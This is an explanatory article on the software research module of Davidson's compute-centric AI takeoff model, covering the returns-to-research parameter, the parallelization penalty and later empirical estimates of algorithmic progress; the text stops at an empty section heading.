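# The software research module of the compute-centric AI takeoff model

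## What does the software research module do in the takeoff model?

In AI forecasting, "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a large effect on the economy to being able to do nearly all the mental work that people do. The Full Takeoff Model is a computer simulation of that period. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), designed it and released it with a draft report in January 2023. Open Philanthropy put his summary on its website that June. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and built a website where anyone can change the inputs. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced the website. The simulation covers AI software, AI hardware, spending and the world economy. Its software research module calculates how fast research effort improves AI algorithms, with AI systems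 doing a growing share of the research.

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%, an interval called takeoff time. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, which includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the physical repair. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from handing the task to AI and could finish the necessary engineering and reorganisation within a year if they made it a priority. Takeoff time therefore depends on what AI could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

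The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, as Davidson concedes. AI might reach 5% through a few one-off successes such as driving, and by 50% the economy may already look very different. Automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since about half of a $100 trillion world economy goes to labour. In 2023 Davidson put AI at less than 1%. His headline estimate for the length of takeoff is about 3 years, the median of 10,000 simulated runs with widely scattered results. His summary gives 2.9 years, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on the website gives 3.6.

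### A distance and a speed

The calculation behind that answer treats takeoff as a distance to cross at a certain speed, and measures both in computation.

Training an AI system takes a number of arithmetic operations, and the number of operations available is the physical compute. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer of them. Software efficiency is how much one operation achieves compared with the same operation using 2020 algorithms; if today's algorithms need a tenth of the operations that 2020 algorithms needed, software efficiency is 10. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. For the largest training run in the world at any date, this gives the identity on which the whole model rests:

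effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run, each dollar buys 10^17 operations, and software efficiency is 4. The run uses 10^25 operations of physical compute and 4 × 10^25 of effective compute. Doubling any of the three factors doubles effective compute, so in this accounting, doubling software efficiency is equivalent to doubling physical compute.

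Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. These rates are continuous, so a quantity growing at rate g is e^(gt) times as large after t years. If software efficiency and operations per dollar each grow at 40% a year and spending grows at 30%, effective compute grows at 110% a year, and a millionfold increase takes about 13 years.

The distance is the effective compute gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20%. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, but he considers about 1 to about 8 orders of magnitude plausible. In his central scenario, AI can do 20% of tasks after a training run of 10^32 effective operations and all of them after one of 10^36.

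The evidence for that figure is thin. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had a training run about 300 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which makes 5 orders of magnitude. Human brains suggest a smaller number. Studies of brain size and IQ imply about 5 extra points for a brain 10% larger. Extrapolating to a brain ten times larger gives a gain of about 120 points, surely enough to go from a fifth of all cognitive work to all of it. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be 2 orders of magnitude. But this comparison puts intelligence on a single scale, and machines' abilities are uneven. In the full-length version of his work, *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that a person with an IQ of 45 cannot multiply seven-digit numbers mentally, though calculators can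 multiply them easily. Machines might therefore do 20% of tasks long before they can do the rest, which would widen the gap. On the other hand, partly automating a job is awkward, so the gap would be narrower if firms get little out of AI until it can do almost the whole job.

Takeoff time is roughly the gap divided by the speed at which effective compute grows. At half an order of magnitude a year, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes 8 years to cross. A gap of 1 would take 2 years and a gap of 8 would take 16, so uncertainty about the gap alone can change the answer by many years. This calculation leaves out the fact that an AI that can do a task cannot replace everyone who does it until there are enough chips to run the copies. According to the footnotes in an older copy of the summary from Open Philanthropy, this mostly changes the result by less than a year.

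### From a fixed trend to a research process

Davidson took this framework from his colleague Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors", usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra used comparisons with brains and other biological systems to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. She then projected when a training run would reach that size, assuming that software efficiency would double every 2 to 3 years until it reached a maximum, regardless of how many researchers laboratories employed.

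Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes two major changes to this scheme. The first is that software and hardware now improve in response to research. They follow what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model, in which progress depends on accumulated effort and each gain takes more effort than the last. A parameter r, the returns to software research, sets how much progress a given amount of research produces. The second change is that AI does part of the research well before it can do everything.

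The growth rates below come from the full-length report. The rates for the Full Takeoff Model cover only human effort, after investors have begun to spend heavily.

| Factor | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model, without AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | about 28%, up to a maximum | about 31% |
| Operations per dollar | about 28%, up to a maximum | about 25% at first, rising over many years towards 88% |
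| Dollars spent on the largest run | 28%, later 3% | about 97% at first, later 22% |

The first row hardly changes. Software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years at a growth rate of 28% a year, and every 2.2 years at 31%. The rates are close partly because Davidson adopted Cotra's cautious view of how fast the relevant algorithms improve. As long as people do all the research, then, replacing the trend with a module makes almost no difference to software. At 31% a year, software improvements alone would take about 30 years to cross a gap of 4 orders of magnitude. The module matters because it takes research effort as an input, and AI can supply that effort.

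Using the same assumptions as Bio Anchors about how much compute full automation requires, Davidson gets a median date of 2043 for full automation, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors. In his central scenario, he attributes about 6 years of the difference between the two approaches to help from AI systems that cannot yet do everything, and about 2 years to faster growth in spending. Only some of the 6 years comes from the software module, because the figure also includes AI's help with chip design and with growing the economy that pays for the chips.

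The heavy spending begins at what Davidson calls "wake-up", when investors and governments see AI's economic potential. He places it at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year, although a footnote in the older copy has 3%. Growth in human inputs to software research then rises only modestly, from about 20% a year to 25%, while growth in hardware research jumps from about 4% to 17%. The share of the world's computing power assigned to AI researchers matters more to the module, and it climbs steeply after wake-up.

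Wake-up is one of the cruder parts of the model. Davidson assumes the change in spending rather than deriving it from what investors stand to gain, and he lists this as one of the model's limitations. In mid-2023, the reviewer at the blog Astral Codex Ten took the single date to be a simplification of a gradual process, and thought Davidson's guess of around 2034 already looked far too late.

### Once round the loop

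The simulation moves forward in small time steps. It is built around three production functions, which are formulas that calculate output from labour, capital and computing power. One covers goods and services, one covers hardware research, and one covers software research.

If research doubles software efficiency, the effective compute of the largest training run doubles too, even if nobody buys another chip. A doubling is 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it covers about a thirteenth of a gap of 4 orders of magnitude. The model then uses a curve to estimate the share of tasks that an AI trained with that much effective compute can do. The curve passes through 20% at one end of the gap and 100% at the other. As some research tasks move to AI systems, the people who did them spread out over the remaining tasks, and the AI systems can far outnumber the people they replaced. Research effort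 therefore rises, and the next software improvement arrives sooner than it would have with people alone.

Doubling software efficiency also increases research effort more directly, because a fixed set of chips can then run twice as many AI systems. This happens even if AI has not learned to do any new tasks.

Neither route guarantees that progress speeds up, because each doubling of software efficiency takes more research than the one before. Progress speeds up only if the loop increases research fast enough to more than offset that rising difficulty, and whether it does depends on the model's input values.

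Hardware research has a similar loop, and so does the economy as a whole, through the money available for chips. The software loop is the fastest because a better algorithm can run on every existing chip at once, whereas chips with a better design have to be manufactured first, which may require building a new factory. Davidson also assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the average job. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it might already be doing 40% of those in research, so the software loop is already running before the 20% point, where the model starts measuring takeoff.

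With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff takes about 12 years in the full simulation without AI's help, and about 5 with it. (The simple division above gave 8, but it leaves out several bottlenecks.) That reduction from 12 to 5 is the combined effect of the three loops.

Because of this loop, widening the gap while holding fixed the compute needed for full automation makes takeoff last longer but full automation arrive earlier. AI good enough to help with research is then easier to build, so it arrives sooner. Davidson found that, in the model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three.

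### What counts as software

In the model, "software" means only the ideas and algorithms for training AI, which excludes applications, websites and most other code. All progress in this software, whether it lets developers train an existing system with less compute or gives AI new abilities, enters the model as one number, the gain in effective compute per operation.

The model makes the strong assumption that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train fully capable AI with 2020 algorithms, if experts had been given 2 to 5 years to experiment with that compute. Discoveries since then only reduce the compute required. Davidson therefore assumes that AI reaches full automation by improving and scaling up the current kind of machine learning, without a new paradigm, and that its abilities rise smoothly as research accumulates.

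People associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that takeoff will be sudden, object that somebody might find a kind of AI that works much better than deep learning, according to the reviewer at Astral Codex Ten. Calculations based on compute would then no longer matter. Davidson gives about a 6% chance to a jump of more than ten years' progress at once around the human level. He started from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which found large discontinuities in 20 of 38 technological trends. He divided that rate by four because the group had gone looking for discontinuities, and by four again because general intelligence is broad and recent AI progress has been continuous. He then doubled the result in response to an argument about how abruptly humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees. The survey is real evidence, but all three adjustments are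 judgements, and someone who skipped the second division would get about 25%.

The model also has no separate quantity for training data or for the simulated environments used to train AI systems, although developers need both. Davidson thought this omission could bias the result in either direction, depending on how quickly the supply grows, but noted that high-quality data were not doubling every 1 to 3 years as compute was. His own forecast made takeoff about 30% longer than in the simulation, to allow for work such as gathering data and for delays in using AI for research and moving people to new tasks.

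## How does research effort turn into better software?

The module keeps a running total of software research. Each year's work is the annual input, and all the annual inputs so far add up to the cumulative research input. Software efficiency depends on that total through the returns to software research, r: whenever cumulative input doubles, efficiency doubles r times. With A for software efficiency, R for cumulative input and c for a constant, the rule is

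A = c × R^r

Davidson's central value for r is 1.25, half of what he found for image-recognition software. Doubling the total of all software research therefore multiplies efficiency by 2^1.25, or about 2.4. Raising a quantity to the power r multiplies its growth rate by r, so the same rule in growth rates is

growth rate of software efficiency = r × growth rate of cumulative input

If cumulative input grows at 10% a year, efficiency grows at 12.5%.

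Under this rule, the long-run pace of progress depends on how fast research is growing, not on its size. A field with a million researchers progresses no faster than one with a thousand if both have the same r and the same growth rate. If research stops growing, progress slows. Suppose research has grown at 25% a year for decades, so that efficiency doubles every 2.2 years. If hiring then stops and the same number of people keep working, the next three doublings take about 3, 5 and 9 years.

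### Why each doubling takes more work

To double software efficiency, researchers must multiply cumulative input by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. For r = 1.25 this factor is 1.74, so a doubling that took 1,000 researcher-years would be followed by one that took 1,740. Ten doublings later, each doubling takes 256 times as much research as the first. Multiplying software efficiency by 10,000, enough to cross a gap of 4 orders of magnitude on its own, would require cumulative research to grow to about 1,600 times its starting level.

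*Takeoff speeds report* gives a rough estimate of the researcher-years needed to double software efficiency. Davidson guesses that about 20,000 good researchers were working on AI software. If they doubled efficiency every two years, a doubling took 40,000 researcher-years. He then supposes that cumulative research grows a hundredfold before AI can do every cognitive task, which would take 20 years at 23% growth a year. At that point, the next doubling would take about 4 million researcher-years.

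Other fields have very different values of r. For computer hardware, judging by graphics chips since 2006, each doubling of cumulative research has produced about 5.2 doublings of operations per dollar, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last. For the economy as a whole, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues put r at about a third, which means each doubling of productivity takes eight times as much effort as the last. Davidson's value for software is much closer to the economy's than to hardware's.

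When economists say that ideas are getting harder to find, they mean that each new idea takes more research effort than the last. They count a fixed percentage improvement, say 1%, as one idea, so researchers may be finding ideas more slowly even while making larger absolute gains than ever.

The usual way to write the law, which goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, starts from the speed of progress at a single moment:

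dA/dt = δ × I × A^φ

The left side is the rate at which efficiency rises, I is the annual research input, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects present research. If φ is 0, a year's research adds the same absolute amount to efficiency however good software already is. If φ is above 0, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive in absolute terms. If φ is below 0, the easy discoveries have already been made, so a year's research adds less than it used to.

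Getting from this equation to the running total takes two steps. Dividing both sides by A^φ leaves only annual research on the right, apart from the constant. Adding up both sides over time then gives

A^(1 − φ) / (1 − φ) = δ × R

so A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), and r = 1/(1 − φ).

An r of 1.25 corresponds to a φ of 0.2. Once efficiency has doubled, a year's research adds 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as much efficiency as before. But the base is twice as large, so the percentage gain is only 57% of what it was, and the next doubling takes 1.74 times as much research as the last. At φ = 1, percentage gains would never get harder, and a research team of constant size could keep efficiency growing exponentially, as in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model.

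### The parallelization penalty

So far, the law treats 1,000 researchers working for a year as equal to 100 researchers working for ten. In practice, a large team gets less done per person because people duplicate each other's work or have to wait for results they need. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The model represents it by counting each year's input I as I^λ, where the exponent λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. Cumulative input is then the sum of these reduced amounts.

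Davidson's rough guess for λ in *Takeoff speeds report* is two-thirds. At that value, doubling the number of researchers gives 1.59 times as much progress that year, and multiplying it by 1,000 gives 100 times as much. By the same formula, a single researcher who thought 1,000 times faster would achieve ten times as much as 1,000 ordinary researchers working in parallel.

Some evidence suggests that λ is below 1, though it comes from research in general rather than AI research specifically. *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey by Epoch AI researchers Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), cites a meta-analysis by the economists Sequeira and Neves, which found that returns diminish fairly strongly when a field adds more research effort at one time.

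The history of a field cannot usually reveal λ and r separately. Suppose annual input grows steadily at a rate g. Then I^λ grows at λ × g, and after a while so does the running total, so efficiency grows at r × λ × g. Someone who sees research growing at 20% a year and efficiency at 25% can work out that r × λ is 1.25, and nothing more. All of these pairs fit equally well:

| λ | r | Immediate speed-up from ten times as much research |
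|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 10 times |
| 2/3 | 1.875 | 4.6 times |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 3.2 times |

As long as research keeps growing steadily, the three pairs also give the same forecast, which is why Davidson sets λ to 1 in most of his explanations and calls the whole 1.25 "r". The forecasts differ when the amount of research changes suddenly, as the last column shows. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence for a model of AI takeoff, because AI systems could expand the research effort very quickly, and we can't infer how software would respond from decades of steady growth in human research.

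The two works also define r differently. Erdil and colleagues write β (beta) for 1 − φ and define r as λ/β, so their r already includes the parallelization penalty. Once Davidson allows for a penalty, his r is 1/β, which must be multiplied by λ to be comparable with theirs.

### How far to trust the law

Davidson uses this law because economists generally consider it the best model of research. He adds in a footnote to *Takeoff speeds report* that he finds most of the alternatives implausible, so "best" means only that the law broadly fits the evidence and has no glaring flaws, not that it is well confirmed.

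Erdil and colleagues argue that any serious measure of research input should at least predict progress better than an equation with λ = 0, in which the amount of research makes no difference. Often no available measure does significantly better. It is more likely that people are measuring the wrong thing, or have too little data to tell, than that research is useless.

Research effort is easy to mismeasure. Software may improve partly because researchers have more computing power for experiments, and a count of researchers would miss that. Someone studying chess programs could count only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count can grow far faster because it starts from a smaller number, and a faster-growing input means a lower estimate of r. Measuring spending instead can also mislead, because part of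 a doubled budget may go to higher salaries for the same people. Bloom and his colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study, but gave up because they could not assemble a record of all the relevant research, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs.

### How fast will human research grow?

The law turns a forecast of research into a forecast of software, so using it requires a figure for how fast research will grow. Davidson sets the growth rates in the simulation himself, including the rise from 20% to 25% a year at wake-up. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists labour among the quantities that vary independently of the rest of the economy.

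The 20% comes from a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated the number of researchers by counting authors on machine-learning papers. He weighted each author by the average scientific salary in their country. After Davidson's correction for inflation, research input from 2012 to 2020 grew 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in natural language processing and 42% in work on graphs (networks of linked items).

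Davidson thought the true rates were probably lower. The number of people named on papers may not track the number of full-time researchers, and the salary weights don't account for most newcomers to a fast-growing field being young. He took the lowest of the three figures, partly for these reasons and partly because he had used computer vision to estimate r.

Using the same series twice means that an error in it largely cancels out. If research had actually grown at 40% a year, r would be half as large, but the forecast for future research would presumably be about twice as high, so predicted software progress would hardly change. An error in the *change* from past to future growth, here from 20% to 25%, would not cancel out.

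*Takeoff speeds report* draws its evidence for that change mostly from other fields. To forecast spending on hardware research, Davidson first looked for cases in which a country or company had expanded research quickly. US defence research grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research grew at 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. Between 2016 and 2021, research budgets grew at 19% a year at the chip designer Nvidia and at 17% a year at ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. The number of papers about covid-19 rose almost a hundredfold in the first half of 2020. This suggested to Davidson that scientists can change fields quickly, although he doubted that the newcomers added nearly as much as the established experts.

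From these cases he guessed 17% a year for hardware. He chose a higher figure for software, 25%, because the field was smaller, with perhaps $10–20 billion of annual spending against $70 billion for semiconductor research, and already seemed to be growing faster than 17%. He said he would be surprised by less than 15% or more than 40%. He describes his investment forecasts as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The description fits this one, since none of the precedents involves AI software and the step from 20% to 25% is a judgement about how much difference very strong demand would make.

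Davidson means these figures to cover real research only, so he would not count it as growth if demand for AI researchers doubled their salaries and nobody new joined. He expects talent to be the main limit, because someone who tried to spend $100 billion on AI researchers would have to wait for the field to attract and train them. Assuming that salaries normally rise by 2% a year, he equates 25% growth in spending with 23% growth in the number of researchers.

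With r at 1.25, when cumulative research input grows 25% a year, the model's software efficiency grows 31% a year (1.25 × 25%) and doubles every 2.2 years. At the ends of Davidson's range for input growth, it would double every 3.7 years (15% growth) or every 1.4 years (40% growth).

### Why software responds slowly

The growth rate of software efficiency approaches 31% over time. Wake-up changes the growth of *annual* research, but efficiency depends on *cumulative* research, most of which was done before wake-up.

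Suppose that researchers have done 100 units of work in total by the time of wake-up. If research has been growing at 20% a year for a long time, they are now adding 20 units a year, since that is what makes the total grow at 20%. From then on, annual research grows at 25%. With r = 1.25 and no parallelization penalty, the figures are:

| Years after wake-up | Research per year | Cumulative research | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of software efficiency |
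|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 33 | 152 | 21.7% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 70 | 299 | 23.3% | 29.2% |
| 10 | 244 | 995 | 24.5% | 30.6% |

Even after ten years, software growth has not quite reached 31% a year. Five years after wake-up, software is 3.9 times as efficient as it was at the start. It would have been 4.8 times as efficient if growth had jumped to 31% at once, and 3.5 times if wake-up had never happened. In a takeoff that lasts about five years, the faster growth of human research therefore makes software only about 13% more efficient.

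The delay matters more for hardware, where the change at wake-up is larger. In Davidson's example, annual hardware spending switches from 5% growth to 17%, but growth in cumulative spending takes about 8 years to pass 10%.

A parallelization penalty lengthens the delay before the research total reaches its new growth rate, because each year's research adds less relative to that total. With λ at two-thirds, and r raised to 1.875 to keep their product at 1.25, software growth in the example would be 28.2% after five years instead of 29.2%.

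A sudden jump in spending would have the opposite effect. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson worries that his treatment of hardware is too cautious because wake-up only raises the growth rate, whereas investors might double research budgets almost overnight. If software research budgets doubled this way in the example above, researchers would add 40 units a year to a total of 100, and software growth would jump from 25% to 50% before falling back towards 31%. With λ at two-thirds, it would reach only about 40%.

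## Where does the returns value of 1.25 come from, and do later measurements support it?

Davidson estimated r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research, which works when both have grown steadily for a long time.

For efficiency, he used *AI and Efficiency*, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI tracked progress in image recognition. They started from AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, and measured how much computation later algorithms needed to train an equally accurate one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the total saving between 2012 and 2019 as 44-fold. The computation needed halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew 52% a year. For research, Davidson used the 20% a year that Besiroglu had found for computer vision. The result is

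r = 52% ÷ 20% ≈ 2.5

Davidson then halved this to 1.25, because he expected software for general AI to improve more slowly than software for a single benchmark. In the simulated runs, r varies from 0.8 to 5. If human research grows at 25% a year, efficiency eventually doubles every 3.5 years at r = 0.8, every 13 months at r = 2.5 and every 7 months at r = 5. The range extends much further above 1.25 than below it, and its geometric mean is 2.

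### Was he right to halve it?

The halving comes from Cotra's Bio Anchors report, which assumes efficiency doubles every 2 to 3 years instead of every 16 months. Cotra argued that researchers working on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind the OpenAI measurement, find out quickly whether an idea works. She expected researchers to be worse at reducing the compute needed for something nobody had done, such as training a transformative AI.

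In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson adds that people may tend to measure progress in the fields where it is fastest, so the average across AI could be slower. He also notes, as a reason against halving, that some new algorithms save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, and training fully capable AI would take a very large run. In the end he kept his assumption consistent with Cotra's.

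Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who commented on Davidson's drafts and later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagreed. When the model came out, he recommended setting r to 2.5 because he thought it fit the evidence better.

Davidson's point about which fields people measure may well show that AI in general improves more slowly than image recognition, but it doesn't show that r is lower. Because r measures progress *relative to research*, a field can improve slowly and still have a high r if its research is growing slowly. SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, are an example. In the data that Erdil and colleagues used, these programs doubled in efficiency every 2 years, while image recognition took 9 months. Yet r was about 3.5 for SAT solvers and 1.4 for image recognition, because the number of people writing about SAT solvers grew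 only about 8% a year. Davidson halved the growth of efficiency but left the growth of research at 20%, thereby assuming that research in the slower fields was growing just as fast.

Cotra's argument is harder to test. Language models are closer to general AI than image recognition is, and Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training efficiency of language models had doubled about every 8 months. That is growth of 104% a year, twice the ImageNet rate. Dividing 104% by Besiroglu's 36% for research on natural language gives an r of about 2.9, so moving to a broader kind of AI does not seem to have lowered the ratio. But benchmarks only measure progress on tasks that AI systems can already attempt, and Cotra was writing about a system that nobody had trained. Kokotajlo is right that 2.5 is closer to the data Davidson had, while 1.25 reflects a judgement about how far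 those data apply to general AI.

### How solid is 2.5?

Even without the halving, the answer depends heavily on whose data one uses. In 2022 Erdil and Besiroglu studied image recognition again, using a statistical model that averages over many networks instead of tracking one level of accuracy. They found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, or grew 92% a year, compared with OpenAI's 52%.

The research figure is just as uncertain. For their own estimate of r, Erdil and colleagues counted the authors of papers about both computer vision and deep learning, and their results imply that this number grew about 64% a year. Besiroglu's salary-weighted count for computer vision grew 20%. Combining the two measures of efficiency with the two measures of research gives four values of r:

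| | Research grew 20% a year | Research grew 64% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grew 52% a year | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Efficiency grew 92% a year | 4.6 | 1.4 |

All four describe image recognition over roughly the same decade, and the highest is almost six times the lowest. Davidson's range of 0.8 to 5 just about covers them. Changing only the data can move the estimate across roughly that whole range, wide as it looks for a single parameter.

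Another problem is that Davidson's 20% is the growth rate of *annual* research, not of the cumulative total. He points out in a footnote that if research was growing more slowly before 2012, the total grew more slowly than annual research did, so dividing by 20% makes r too low.

The error can be large. Suppose research had grown at 10% a year for a long time before 2012 and at 20% a year afterwards. The total would then have grown by about 14% a year on average from 2012 to 2020, and the 52% growth in efficiency would imply an r of 3.8. This assumes that all earlier work on computer vision counts towards the total. If only deep learning counts, researchers had done very little of it by 2012, and the total could have grown faster than the annual amount. If the total started at one year's work, it would have grown by 38% a year, which makes r about 1.4. So the direction of the bias depends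 on which old research was useful for the new methods. Davidson's own account, in which research grew more slowly before 2012, implies that 2.5 is an underestimate.

### Estimates from Epoch AI

Erdil and colleagues class Davidson's calculation as the "naive" method, good enough for a rough answer. Their survey compares it with better statistical methods in computer chess, the one field where they had detailed records.

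Stockfish is an open-source chess program. Developers propose changes to it, and a shared testing platform checks whether each change makes it play better. The researchers measured research by the number of tests completed each day. They measured efficiency by converting each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. This gave them 255 data points over about a decade. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, so the naive ratio is 2.4, nearly the same as Davidson's figure for image recognition.

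They then fitted the full law of research to the whole history, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps. The best fit had an r of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, and a parallelization penalty of about 0.4. At that r, if testing grows 23% a year, efficiency can grow only 19% a year in the long run. Stockfish improved much faster than that, which is consistent with the law when a project is young and its research total is still small. Its efficiency also jumped in 2020, when developers added a neural network to evaluate positions, and a jump like that raises the naive ratio as if it were an ordinary return on research.

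The chess evidence has weaknesses too. Developers might run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case progress is partly causing the research. But the number of tests did predict progress significantly better than assuming that research makes no difference (p = 0.004). In the same check on data for the US economy, the number of researchers did not predict progress significantly better than that assumption.

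For four other fields they had only an average rate of progress over several years. For each, they started from a broad prior, in which r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 37, and updated it on that average. In the table, the chess range is the estimate plus or minus one standard error, and the other ranges are 90% intervals.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | r | Range | Naive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
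| Computer chess | 15 months | 0.83 | 0.68–0.98 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

The computer vision row appears to support both 1.25 and the naive method, since its two estimates, 1.44 and 1.45, are almost identical. They agree partly because the researchers' prior assumed that efficiency would typically start out growing at r times the rate of research, which is the naive formula, and one data point can't do much to correct that assumption. The SAT solver row is the only one with an interval wholly above 1, the value at which AI-run research can keep speeding itself up, but its efficiency figure is very uncertain. That figure combines a study's statement that algorithms had contributed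 at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises these results for a general audience. It gives the chess estimate the most weight because its data are the best, and concludes that returns above 1 are very plausible but that the evidence isn't strong. It also warns that the computer vision data measure the cost of training a system, while the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs to learn. Neither measures the cost of running AI researchers, which also matters once AI does the research.

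How far to trust the chess result is a judgment call. Its data are far better than anyone has for AI, but Stockfish is a small project with a narrow goal, and nobody knows whether its returns resemble those of an AI laboratory. I would put more weight on computer vision as a comparison for the module, even though its interval is very wide.

### Davidson's own revision

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, arrive at an r of 1.2, almost the same as the 2023 value. They get there by a different route. Their model begins when AI has taken over all AI research and the supply of computing power has stopped growing, and they adjust Epoch AI's computer vision estimate to fit that situation:

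| Step | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also buys more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Gains made after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to ever larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The doubling in the second row arises because Davidson and Houlden define progress differently. They measure software by how many copies of today's AI would be as useful as the improved one. A laboratory that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable system on the same chips, which they judge equivalent to about two doublings in the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5.

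The factor of 9/16 replaces Epoch AI's 9-month doubling time with the 16 months that OpenAI measured. Epoch AI's figure comes from a period in which researchers kept getting more hardware, and some of their discoveries may have been easy ones that nobody could have tried at a smaller scale. OpenAI largely avoided this problem by tracking a fixed level of accuracy. For the last row, Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, about 10 orders of magnitude away, and that software will have covered 3 of those by 2030.

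Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and the central value could easily have been different. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps give about 0.6. In an appendix, they leave out capability and get 1 to 2, but they also leave out the reductions in the last three rows of the table. Applying those would lower the result to between 0.3 and 0.6.

The match between 1.2 and 1.25 is therefore mostly a coincidence. They measure different kinds of output under different conditions, and the revised figure of 1.2 is not reduced to account for general AI being harder to improve than image recognition, which was the only reason for the halving in 2023. The closest equivalent to the module's r is the 1.4 at the top of the table, because it describes training efficiency while people did the research and their computing power was growing.

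### How fast do algorithms improve?

Most work since 2023 has measured the speed of progress without estimating r. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, February 2026) collects the published estimates for language models, which range from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold gain in efficiency per year. Ho's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

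Researchers get these numbers in two main ways. One is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and draw a line through them. Usually only a few models qualify, and some of the lines imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. The other way is to fit a statistical model that relates ability to compute and date. Ho's 2024 estimate used this method and assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that this assumption is false and could bias the result in either direction. True growth might be as much as nine times slower than Ho estimated.

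Other evidence still points to rapid progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, found gains somewhat higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Ho also compared OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about the same training compute and scored much lower on a test of general knowledge. The comparison implies a 2-fold to 5-fold improvement a year.

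Estimates are much higher for "catch-up" progress, the rate at which the compute needed for an ability falls after somebody has achieved it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts it at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Latecomers can train their models on the output of stronger ones. A laboratory at the frontier can't do that for an ability that no model has yet, so catch-up rates probably overstate how fast the frontier moves.

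These estimates all show much faster software progress than the module does. At the 31% growth rate that Davidson expected after wake-up, efficiency rises 1.36-fold a year, well below the 2-fold at the bottom of Ho's interval. The module therefore underestimated software progress in the period before AI did much of the research, unless Whitfill's correction is near its maximum.

Faster gains don't show that r is too low, because research may also have grown faster than Davidson thought. A 3-fold gain per year is a continuous growth rate of 110%. With r at 1.25, research would have to grow 88% a year to produce it, and a 10-fold gain would require 184%. Those rates are far above the growth in any count of authors, but authors are only part of the research effort. Ho suspects that most of the recent gains come from better training data, and notes that laboratories now spend billions of dollars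 on data. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had over $1 billion in revenue. Counting the benefits of that spending as software progress, but leaving the spending out of research, will overestimate r.

### Why falling prices are a different quantity

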